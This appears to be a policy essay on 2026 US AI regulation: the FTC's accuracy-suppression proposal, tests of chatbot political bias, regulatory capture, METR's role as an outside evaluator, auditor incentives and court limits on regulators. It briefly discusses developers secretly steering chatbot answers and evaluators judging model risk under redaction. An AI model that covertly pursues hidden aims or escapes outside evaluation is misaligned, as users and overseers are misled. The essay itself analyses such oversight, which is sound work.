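The Federal Trade Commission proposed a more careful version of the theory in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which addresses how the ban on deceptive practices applies to companies that market AI. The statement starts from the premise that truth and accuracy are "in many cases implicit objectives" when people ask AI systems for something, as quoted in comments filed by the think tank TechFreedom (2026). On this theory, a company that sells a chatbot as useful implies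 that it aims for accurate answers, and it misleads its customers if it secretly steers the answers towards another goal.

Under the FTC's proposed policy, a company's motive for deceptively steering its AI product would make no difference. The law firm Reed Smith's summary, *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*, reports that the commission mentions profit, a wish to shape public opinion and even an attempt to obey state law as possible motives. The text reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains that a company might avoid liability by being honest about its model's aims.

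This rule is sound in its narrowest form. Mint's *'Everyone should be deeply suspicious'* gives the example of a company that promises neutrality while deliberately directing its chatbot towards liberal views. The company would be just as deceptive if it favoured conservative views. An investigator could compare the promise with the chatbot's standing instructions, the guidelines for the people who rate its answers, and staff messages. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a national security think tank, adds that people now rely on AI for legal, financial and medical guidance, so they have an interest in knowing about hidden aims.

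Hidden steering is much harder to infer from the answers. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* points out that AI systems already give different answers to the same question, and that the commission has no test to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one. There is also no unsteered chatbot for comparison, since developers train every model to prefer some answers to others. The law firm ZwillGen argues in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the proposal misunderstands both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

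### Accurate compared with what

The proposal's main political target is state law on discrimination, and its effect there depends on what "accurate" means. In December 2025 Trump ordered the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models", according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). He singled out Colorado's AI Act. When the FTC (2026) announced its proposal, it claimed that this act "appears to coerce" companies into serving the state's ideological objectives. The original act, which Colorado has since replaced, required measures against algorithmic discrimination. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* replies that the act did not expressly require ideological bias.

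According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, the commission worries that a company might suppress a correct result because it would be worse for a protected group. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that any attempt to correct bias makes a system less accurate.

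Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 in each group would do it well. In the past, managers hired all 40 capable men but only 20 of the capable women. A model trained to copy the managers will do the same. If its developer corrects it to choose all 40 capable women, the model will match the hiring records less closely but predict job performance more accurately. The commission's complaint would be fair if the records had measured performance and the developer had overridden correct predictions just to equalise the numbers. An official has to know what the model was meant to predict before calling either change a distortion.

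The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the commission to withdraw the proposal. EFF (2026) argues that it would have officials judge which answers are accurate enough, that it exceeds the commission's authority, and that its vagueness and political origin invite jawboning, or informal government pressure. The political origin is clear, since the proposal refers directly to the "woke AI" order and the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked the public about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". Whether the constitution protects a model's answers as speech is a separate dispute.

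The public comment period closed on 31 July, and PYMNTS reported that the commission had not said when it might adopt a final version. A policy statement creates no new offence, so the commission would still have to prove deception in each case. If it pursued a company that had secretly biased its chatbot towards the president's party, EFF's suspicion would look much weaker.

### Tests of neutrality

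An agency that wanted evidence of bias could ask for paired prompts, which Vought's guidance mentions as one method. A tester asks a model to argue for higher tariffs, then to argue against them, and compares the two answers. If one is a persuasive essay and the other is three hedged sentences with a warning, the model has treated the two sides unequally.

Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and a Claude model judged whether the answers in each pair were equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. The results deserve some suspicion because Anthropic graded its rivals with its own model, although Gemini scored higher than both Claude models.

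A month earlier, OpenAI had taken a different approach, writing about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another model graded each answer for five faults, including stating a political opinion as its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that emotionally charged prompts caused most of the remaining bias. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any political bias.

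That last figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because most questions people ask ChatGPT are not about politics. If one answer in 100 concerned politics, a rate of 0.01% across all answers would mean that 1% of political answers were biased. An agency should therefore ask for the rate among political answers.

Outside researchers have asked the public instead. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger lean than Democrats, but Democrats often saw one too. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant.

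These results are compatible with the high scores in Anthropic's test, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean one way when asked a direct question. The survey also measures distance from what the respondents consider the middle, which differs between countries and changes over time. If the public moved right, a model could seem to move left even though its answers stayed the same.

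Jillian Fisher and her colleagues argued in 2025 that complete political neutrality is impossible, because developers cannot choose data, words or topics without a point of view. They think developers can still approximate it by, for example, presenting several reasonable positions, being open about a model's leanings or offering users a choice of models. But a model that always gives several positions will sometimes lend credibility to a false one, and customers who choose a chatbot to suit their politics may rarely hear other views.

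### One answer, four scores

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the president's tariffs are good for America, and 80% of the points in its answer are critical. To score the answer for bias, a tester subtracts the share of criticism that a neutral answer would contain:

bias = share of criticism in the answer − share in the baseline.

A positive score means the answer is too critical. The shares in this table are invented, but a tester could estimate the middle two from surveys.

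| Baseline | Criticism in a neutral answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space for each side | 50% | +30 points |
| Public opinion | 60% | +20 points |
| Economists' opinion | 90% | −10 points |
| The government's position | 0% | +80 points |

The same answer counts as biased against the tariffs under three of these measures and in favour of them under the other. Giving each side equal space suits a dispute about values, such as how much higher prices matter compared with jobs in steel towns. It works poorly for factual claims about prices, because their truth doesn't depend on how many people believe them. Economists know more about prices but have no special authority on what steel towns deserve. If public opinion were the baseline, the model would have to change its answer as the polls changed. The last baseline resembles the one behind the Chinese questions on socialist values.

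The "woke AI" order does not settle the choice, because its "truth-seeking" principle supports following the economists while its "ideological neutrality" principle supports giving both sides equal space. A vendor could defend an answer that follows the economists under the first principle, and an official who supported the tariffs could condemn the same answer under the second.

A developer can reduce the problem by training the model to separate the factual part of the question from the part about values. The model would report what studies found about prices and jobs, including where they disagree, and then explain which values lead people to support or oppose the policy. Testers could compare the first part with published research and check whether the second describes each side in terms its supporters would accept. But people also disagree about which questions are factual, and the order's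 treatment of systemic racism is an example.

If Congress or an agency set a pass mark for neutrality, vendors would know what to expect, and two testers might well agree on a score. But whoever chose the baseline would decide which opinions passed. A law could avoid giving officials that choice by requiring developers to publish their test questions, baselines and results, and punishing only false claims about them. Anyone who preferred another baseline could rerun the test with it and publish a different score.

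## Whether auditors, agencies and courts can keep the rules honest

A law that punishes only false claims about a model still needs someone to find out which claims are false. That could be an auditor the developer hires, a government inspector, or a court after someone sues. Any of them may come under pressure from a company with billions of dollars at stake and from a government with a grudge, and protecting them from one can leave them more exposed to the other.

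### Why a company might ask for rules

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, even when its stated purpose is to protect the public. Suppose a rule lets five companies charge their 100 million customers an extra $100m a year in total. Each company gains $20m, so it has good reason to hire lobbyists, while each customer loses $1 and has little reason even to find out about the rule. Politicians therefore hear mostly from the companies. Stigler thought an established industry would especially want the state to keep out new competitors and hold back substitutes for its product.

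For the leading American developers, the substitute is a cheap open-weight model, often from China. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that in September 2026 such models trailed the best closed American ones by just over four months. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, finds it "very suspicious timing" for American companies to call for slower development just as these models undercut their prices. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Both also think the companies' safety fears are genuine. Stigler's argument still applies, because a company can believe in a danger and still profit from the remedy.

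A better test is which companies each clause would burden. A $10m safety report would take 10% of the revenue of a company earning $100m, but only 0.02% for one earning $50bn. But the state laws and Anthropic's proposal mostly spare small developers, so their reporting duties fall on the companies that asked for them and on rivals of similar size. A ban on publishing model weights would be much more suspect, because it would remove a cheap substitute for closed models at no cost to the companies that sell them. There is also a real safety argument for such a ban, since anyone can remove the training that makes an open-weight model refuse dangerous requests.

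An agreed slowdown raises the same suspicion. Byrne points out that Anthropic and OpenAI are by far the largest companies in the market, so coordination between them is a problem under competition law. They would probably need an exemption from Congress.

The industry's political spending does not fit the simplest version of the capture charge, which is that AI companies want strict licensing to protect them from competition. Leading the Future, a political fund whose supporters include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, opposed strong state laws. The Hindustan Times reports that without such opposition, the laws in California and New York would have had higher penalties and exposed companies to more liability. Anthropic backs a rival group that campaigns for regulation. But by September 2026, no leading developer had fully backed any of the big state or federal proposals, except for Anthropic's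 support of California's law.

Industry can also capture a law by weakening it. For a 2024 study, Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, who mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Experts mentioned companies' power to set the agenda in 15 of the interviews and companies' management of information in nine. The study recorded what the experts suspected and could not show how often the influence worked. But the later spending against state laws fits their main fear better than it fits the idea that large developers want strict rules.

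### The dispute over METR

Outside evaluators are supposed to end the companies' control over information. In his September essay, Amodei named METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, as an example of the evaluators he wanted inside AI companies. Conservative critics replied that METR was hardly an outsider. Townhall, drawing partly on the New York Post, noted that METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, who had worked with Amodei and held an early position on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. According to the article, some of METR's leaders have professional or family ties to Christiano. It also alleges that donors linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on AI risk, have supported those around METR and invested in Anthropic. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, questioned METR's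 independence on similar grounds.

METR denies that these connections make it less willing to challenge the companies. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that there is no proof that METR acts on Anthropic's instructions.

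Critics have conflated two possible biases that would have opposite effects on METR's judgments of Anthropic. An evaluator too friendly with Anthropic might excuse its faults, whereas one that shares Anthropic's alarm about AI might exaggerate the danger of every model, including Anthropic's. If METR were much stricter with rivals than with Anthropic, that would suggest favouritism, while being stricter than other evaluators with every company would suggest a shared outlook. Nobody can make either comparison until several evaluators have examined several companies with similar access.

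METR depends on the companies most for access. It raised $71m in six months, so Anthropic could not silence it by withholding money, but Anthropic could ask it to leave. METR's predecessor had less access when it examined GPT-4 in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* recalls that the team said it could not reliably judge the model's risky abilities without testing the final version and doing its own further training on it.

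The terms Anthropic announced in October 2026 are much better. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic offers three levels of access, and evaluators on the lowest need its approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

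METR's first major reports after the announcement came from an assessment that had begun earlier under separate terms. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left out that finding about the threshold.

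The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. It also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up too. His reason may be sound, but readers have to take METR's word for the conclusion. A second evaluator, chosen by somebody other than Anthropic, could examine the same evidence without publishing it.

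Anthropic has begun working with other evaluators, though it chose them itself. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should own no shares in the developer they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. One of its partners is Accenture, a consulting company that helps businesses adopt AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is outside METR's social circle, but it has a stronger commercial reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to pay for independent evaluation.

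### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

An experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the way auditors are paid can matter. Since 1996 the state had required these factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their pollution and reported to the regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

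The system still worked badly. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) for an audit. For most plants, taking and analysing all the required samples would have cost more than that, so auditors were probably skipping some. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the auditors' incentives. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and assigned half of them at random to a new system, which made four changes:

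1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Each reading had a 20% chance of a back-check, an unannounced visit in which an independent technical agency repeated the measurement in the same place, usually within a couple of weeks.
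4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were only just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them.

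Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in pollution levels. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each contributed, though other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They caution that the results may not carry over to other industries. AI audit laws have adopted very little of the package.

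| Change in Gujarat | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Auditors assigned by lottery | None: developers hire their own auditors under Illinois law and the White House accord |
| Payment from a central fund | None: California's voluntary scheme only forbids fees that depend on the result |
| Back-checks | In part: the European Commission can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so |
| Pay for accuracy | None |

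California's planned auditor register and competence criteria are closer to the safeguards Gujarat already had when its audits were failing. They may work better in California if the state enforces them, but Gujarat's experience gives reason to doubt that certification is enough while companies choose and pay their auditors.

Legislators would have to adapt the Gujarat package for AI audits. If each report had a 20% chance of being back-checked, an auditor who filed ten false reports in Gujarat would have had only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of never being checked. At the same rate, an AI auditor with one client and one report a year would have an 80% chance of avoiding a check that year. But there are so few large developers that a regulator could check every audit.

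Having a second auditor repeat the work is a fair test when the first has reported a fact, such as whether test agents can reach the internet. It is a much weaker test of an opinion about a model's hidden tendencies, because two honest auditors may disagree. If the first auditor's pay depended on agreement, they might guess what the second would say instead of giving their own opinion.

The Gujarat reforms also took power from companies and gave it to the regulator, which brings back the risk of political use. Cato praised the White House accord because the government does not license the auditors. Assigning auditors by lottery offers some protection, since an official cannot send a hostile auditor to a company he dislikes. But he could still decide which auditors enter the lottery, so a statute would need to fix the qualifications and let rejected auditors appeal. A levy on developers could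 pay for the audits, just as New York's AI office will charge developers for its own costs.

### Regulators the president can dismiss

Congress used to protect a regulator from political pressure by putting it under a commission whose members the president could remove only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent and held by six votes to three that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority held that officials exercise executive power when they write binding rules for private parties, decide cases within the agency or sue on the government's behalf. Under the ruling, the president must be free to dismiss anyone who leads an agency with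 these powers.

A federal agency that could block or punish the release of a model would need at least one of them, so Congress probably could not protect its leaders from dismissal. On the same day, the Court stopped Trump from removing a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The Congressional Research Service attributes this to the bank's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. A new AI agency would have no comparable history to rely on.

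The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of commissioners, or more than a bare majority, before an agency acts. Suppose an AI commission has three members from the president's party and two from the opposition, and needs four votes to block a model, so the president's allies could not block one by themselves. If he dismissed both opposition members, the remaining three could block nothing until the Senate confirmed replacements. The rule would make it harder to persecute a company but easier to protect one, because a president could stop enforcement by dismissing two people. It would also slow the agency in an emergency.

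The Court left open whether the president can directly dismiss lower officials whom an agency's head appoints, which could matter a great deal for the staff who run safety tests. Congress could instead give some of the technical work to its own office, which would exercise no executive power if it only gave advice. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes such an office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties, to help Congress decide whether the government may use AI for sensitive work such as criminal investigations. The same staff could review the evidence behind a decision to restrict a private company's model. They could embarrass an agency that had invented a danger, but only Congress or a court could overrule the agency.

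Google has suggested an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. The president could not dismiss the new body's staff, but it would be closer to the AI companies, and the stockbrokers' regulator works under a federal commission whose members he can now probably remove. He has less control over state enforcers, though many of them have to win elections, and Congress could override state laws.

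### What a court could stop

Federal judges normally serve for life, so they are better placed than a commissioner to rule against the president. But they can act only when someone with legal grounds sues.

A law can be challenged for vagueness, among other grounds, because constitutional due process forbids laws so unclear that people cannot tell what is illegal or that officials can enforce them as they please. A criminal penalty for releasing a model that is not "aligned with human welfare" would be an obvious candidate for such a challenge. In 2012 the Supreme Court left the broadcast indecency rule in place but set aside indecency findings against Fox and ABC on this ground, because regulators had toughened their policy on brief swearing and nudity only after the broadcasts.

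Judges accept vaguer wording in civil rules for businesses than in criminal laws, and vaguer still when the government is spending its own money. In 1998 the Supreme Court upheld a law telling a federal arts agency to consider "decency" when awarding grants. The vagueness doctrine would therefore do little about an order that bars "woke" models from government contracts. It also wouldn't stop an official from enforcing a clear law only against his opponents.

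Free speech law addresses that last abuse better. If officials punish a company for criticising them, the company can sue even when the law they used is precise, though it has to prove their motive. Free speech law might also stop an order to make a chatbot praise the president's tariffs, but that depends partly on whether a model's answers count as protected speech. In 2025 the judge in the Character.AI case declined, at an early stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech, and the case settled without resolving the question.

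In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The next year, in a case about software that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, another court held that the government can still regulate what code does. On that reasoning, a rule requiring test agents to stay inside a sealed network would be fairly safe from a constitutional challenge, since it concerns what software does to other people's computers. Model weights are harder to classify, because nobody reads them for their ideas, but a researcher who publishes them is sharing the results of her work.

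Free-speech protections could also block some of the milder rules that critics of licensing prefer. In 2024 a federal appeals court halted part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. Developers could use that decision to challenge a rule requiring them to publish how their models treat political topics. They would have a weaker case against a rule requiring them to report a break-in, because that concerns a fact rather than a contested opinion.

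A third protection applies when officials get someone else to punish speech for them. In 2018, Maria Vullo led New York's Department of Financial Services, which now includes the state's new AI office. After a school shooting that year, she allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The National Rifle Association sued, and in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not coerce them into punishing its speech.

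Under this rule, an official who disliked a developer's chatbot could not threaten a cloud company to make it drop the developer, or an evaluator to make it fail the chatbot. The second threat is close to what Byrne fears. But the victim has to know about the threat and be able to prove it. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a few weeks later, social media users sued over the removal of their posts and lost because they could not adequately connect the companies' decisions to pressure from the Biden administration. A chatbot's users would find this even harder, since they rarely know why its answers have changed. The NRA also got no damages from Vullo despite its victory, because an appeals court later ruled that the law had not been clear enough at the time to make her personally liable.

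The fourth ground is ordinary review of agency decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts can overturn a decision that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's powers or skips a required procedure. Since 2024, judges have also had to decide for themselves what a statute means, without deferring to the agency. This would stop an agency from redefining "catastrophic risk" to include an opinion about tariffs.

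Judges can also sometimes reject a false reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because the government's stated purpose, enforcing voting rights, was "contrived". Lawyers found the evidence in the government's own records, but a careful official leaves fewer records, and courts often cannot review an informal warning.

All four protections are weaker in national security cases, because some of the evidence may be secret, judges are reluctant to second-guess predictions about military danger, and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary review. Anthropic's lawsuits against the government only partly succeeded. They defeated the government's boycott but not the company's exclusion from defence work.

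### The price of each safeguard

A legislature could build more protection into the safety statute itself. Every safeguard that critics and supporters have proposed has a cost.

| Safeguard | Abuse it would limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical trigger: the agency may block a model only if, for example, it completes half of a set of cyberattack exercises | Blocking a model for its opinions | Developers aim just below the number, and the agency cannot act on a danger it has no number for |
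| Published reasons | Treating two similar companies differently | They may reveal trade secrets or methods of attack |
| An appeal within days | Harming a company through a short ban that no judge examines | Judges must decide on incomplete evidence, and a dangerous model may return to the market |
| An expiry date for the agency's powers | Keeping a power for years after the reason for it has gone | The power may lapse in a crisis, and companies can lobby against renewal |
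| Several competing auditors | Letting one group's outlook decide every case | More people see the developer's secrets, and companies can shop for the most lenient auditor |

When a legal limit is a fixed number, reported results can cluster just under it, as auditors' false readings did in Gujarat. An AI developer could get a result just under the limit without lying, by training a model to score 49% on exercises with a limit of 50%. Keeping the exercises secret and changing them often would make this harder, but secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the exercises are fair.

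A legislature could reduce the problem by using precise rules before harm occurs and loose ones afterward. It could let officials block a model that has harmed nobody only if the model crosses a numerical threshold, and have courts apply a general duty of reasonable care after an injury. A developer that stayed just below the threshold would still be liable for carelessness. Combining the rules this way would not help much against a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

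Expiry dates on a legal power work only if legislators know how officials have used it. Congress set an expiry date for the section of the Patriot Act used to authorise the phone records programme, then renewed the section several times before the programme became public in 2013. A safety statute with an expiry date would also need to make the agency publish a list of every restriction it imposed, including those it later withdrew.

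Competing auditors will tend to miss the same faults if they use the same tools and trained at the same few companies, just as two copies of one monitoring model would. If the developer chooses which report to submit, it can also commission several and withhold the critical ones. Assigning auditors by lottery and publishing every conclusion would prevent such selection.

None of the safeguards in the table would catch a telephone call in which an official hints at an investigation. A statute could require officials to record every request they make to a developer about a model's answers or release, and to give the records to both parties in Congress within a fixed time. This would slow some legitimate warnings, and a determined official could ignore it, but it would help honest staff refuse improper requests. A missing record would also be a violation that an investigator could prove without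 establishing the official's motive.

Officials could also bypass the statute by using export controls or purchasing law. To prevent this, Congress could make the statute the only way for the government to stop an American company from releasing a model in the United States. The government would then be slower to respond to any danger that Congress had not foreseen.

Congress tried this approach with wiretapping in 1978, when it made a new law and the existing criminal wiretap statutes the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance inside the United States. After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised some wiretaps without the court orders the law required, and the public did not find out until 2005. A developer would at least know that the government had blocked its model, but whether it went to court would depend on how much other business it had with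 the government.
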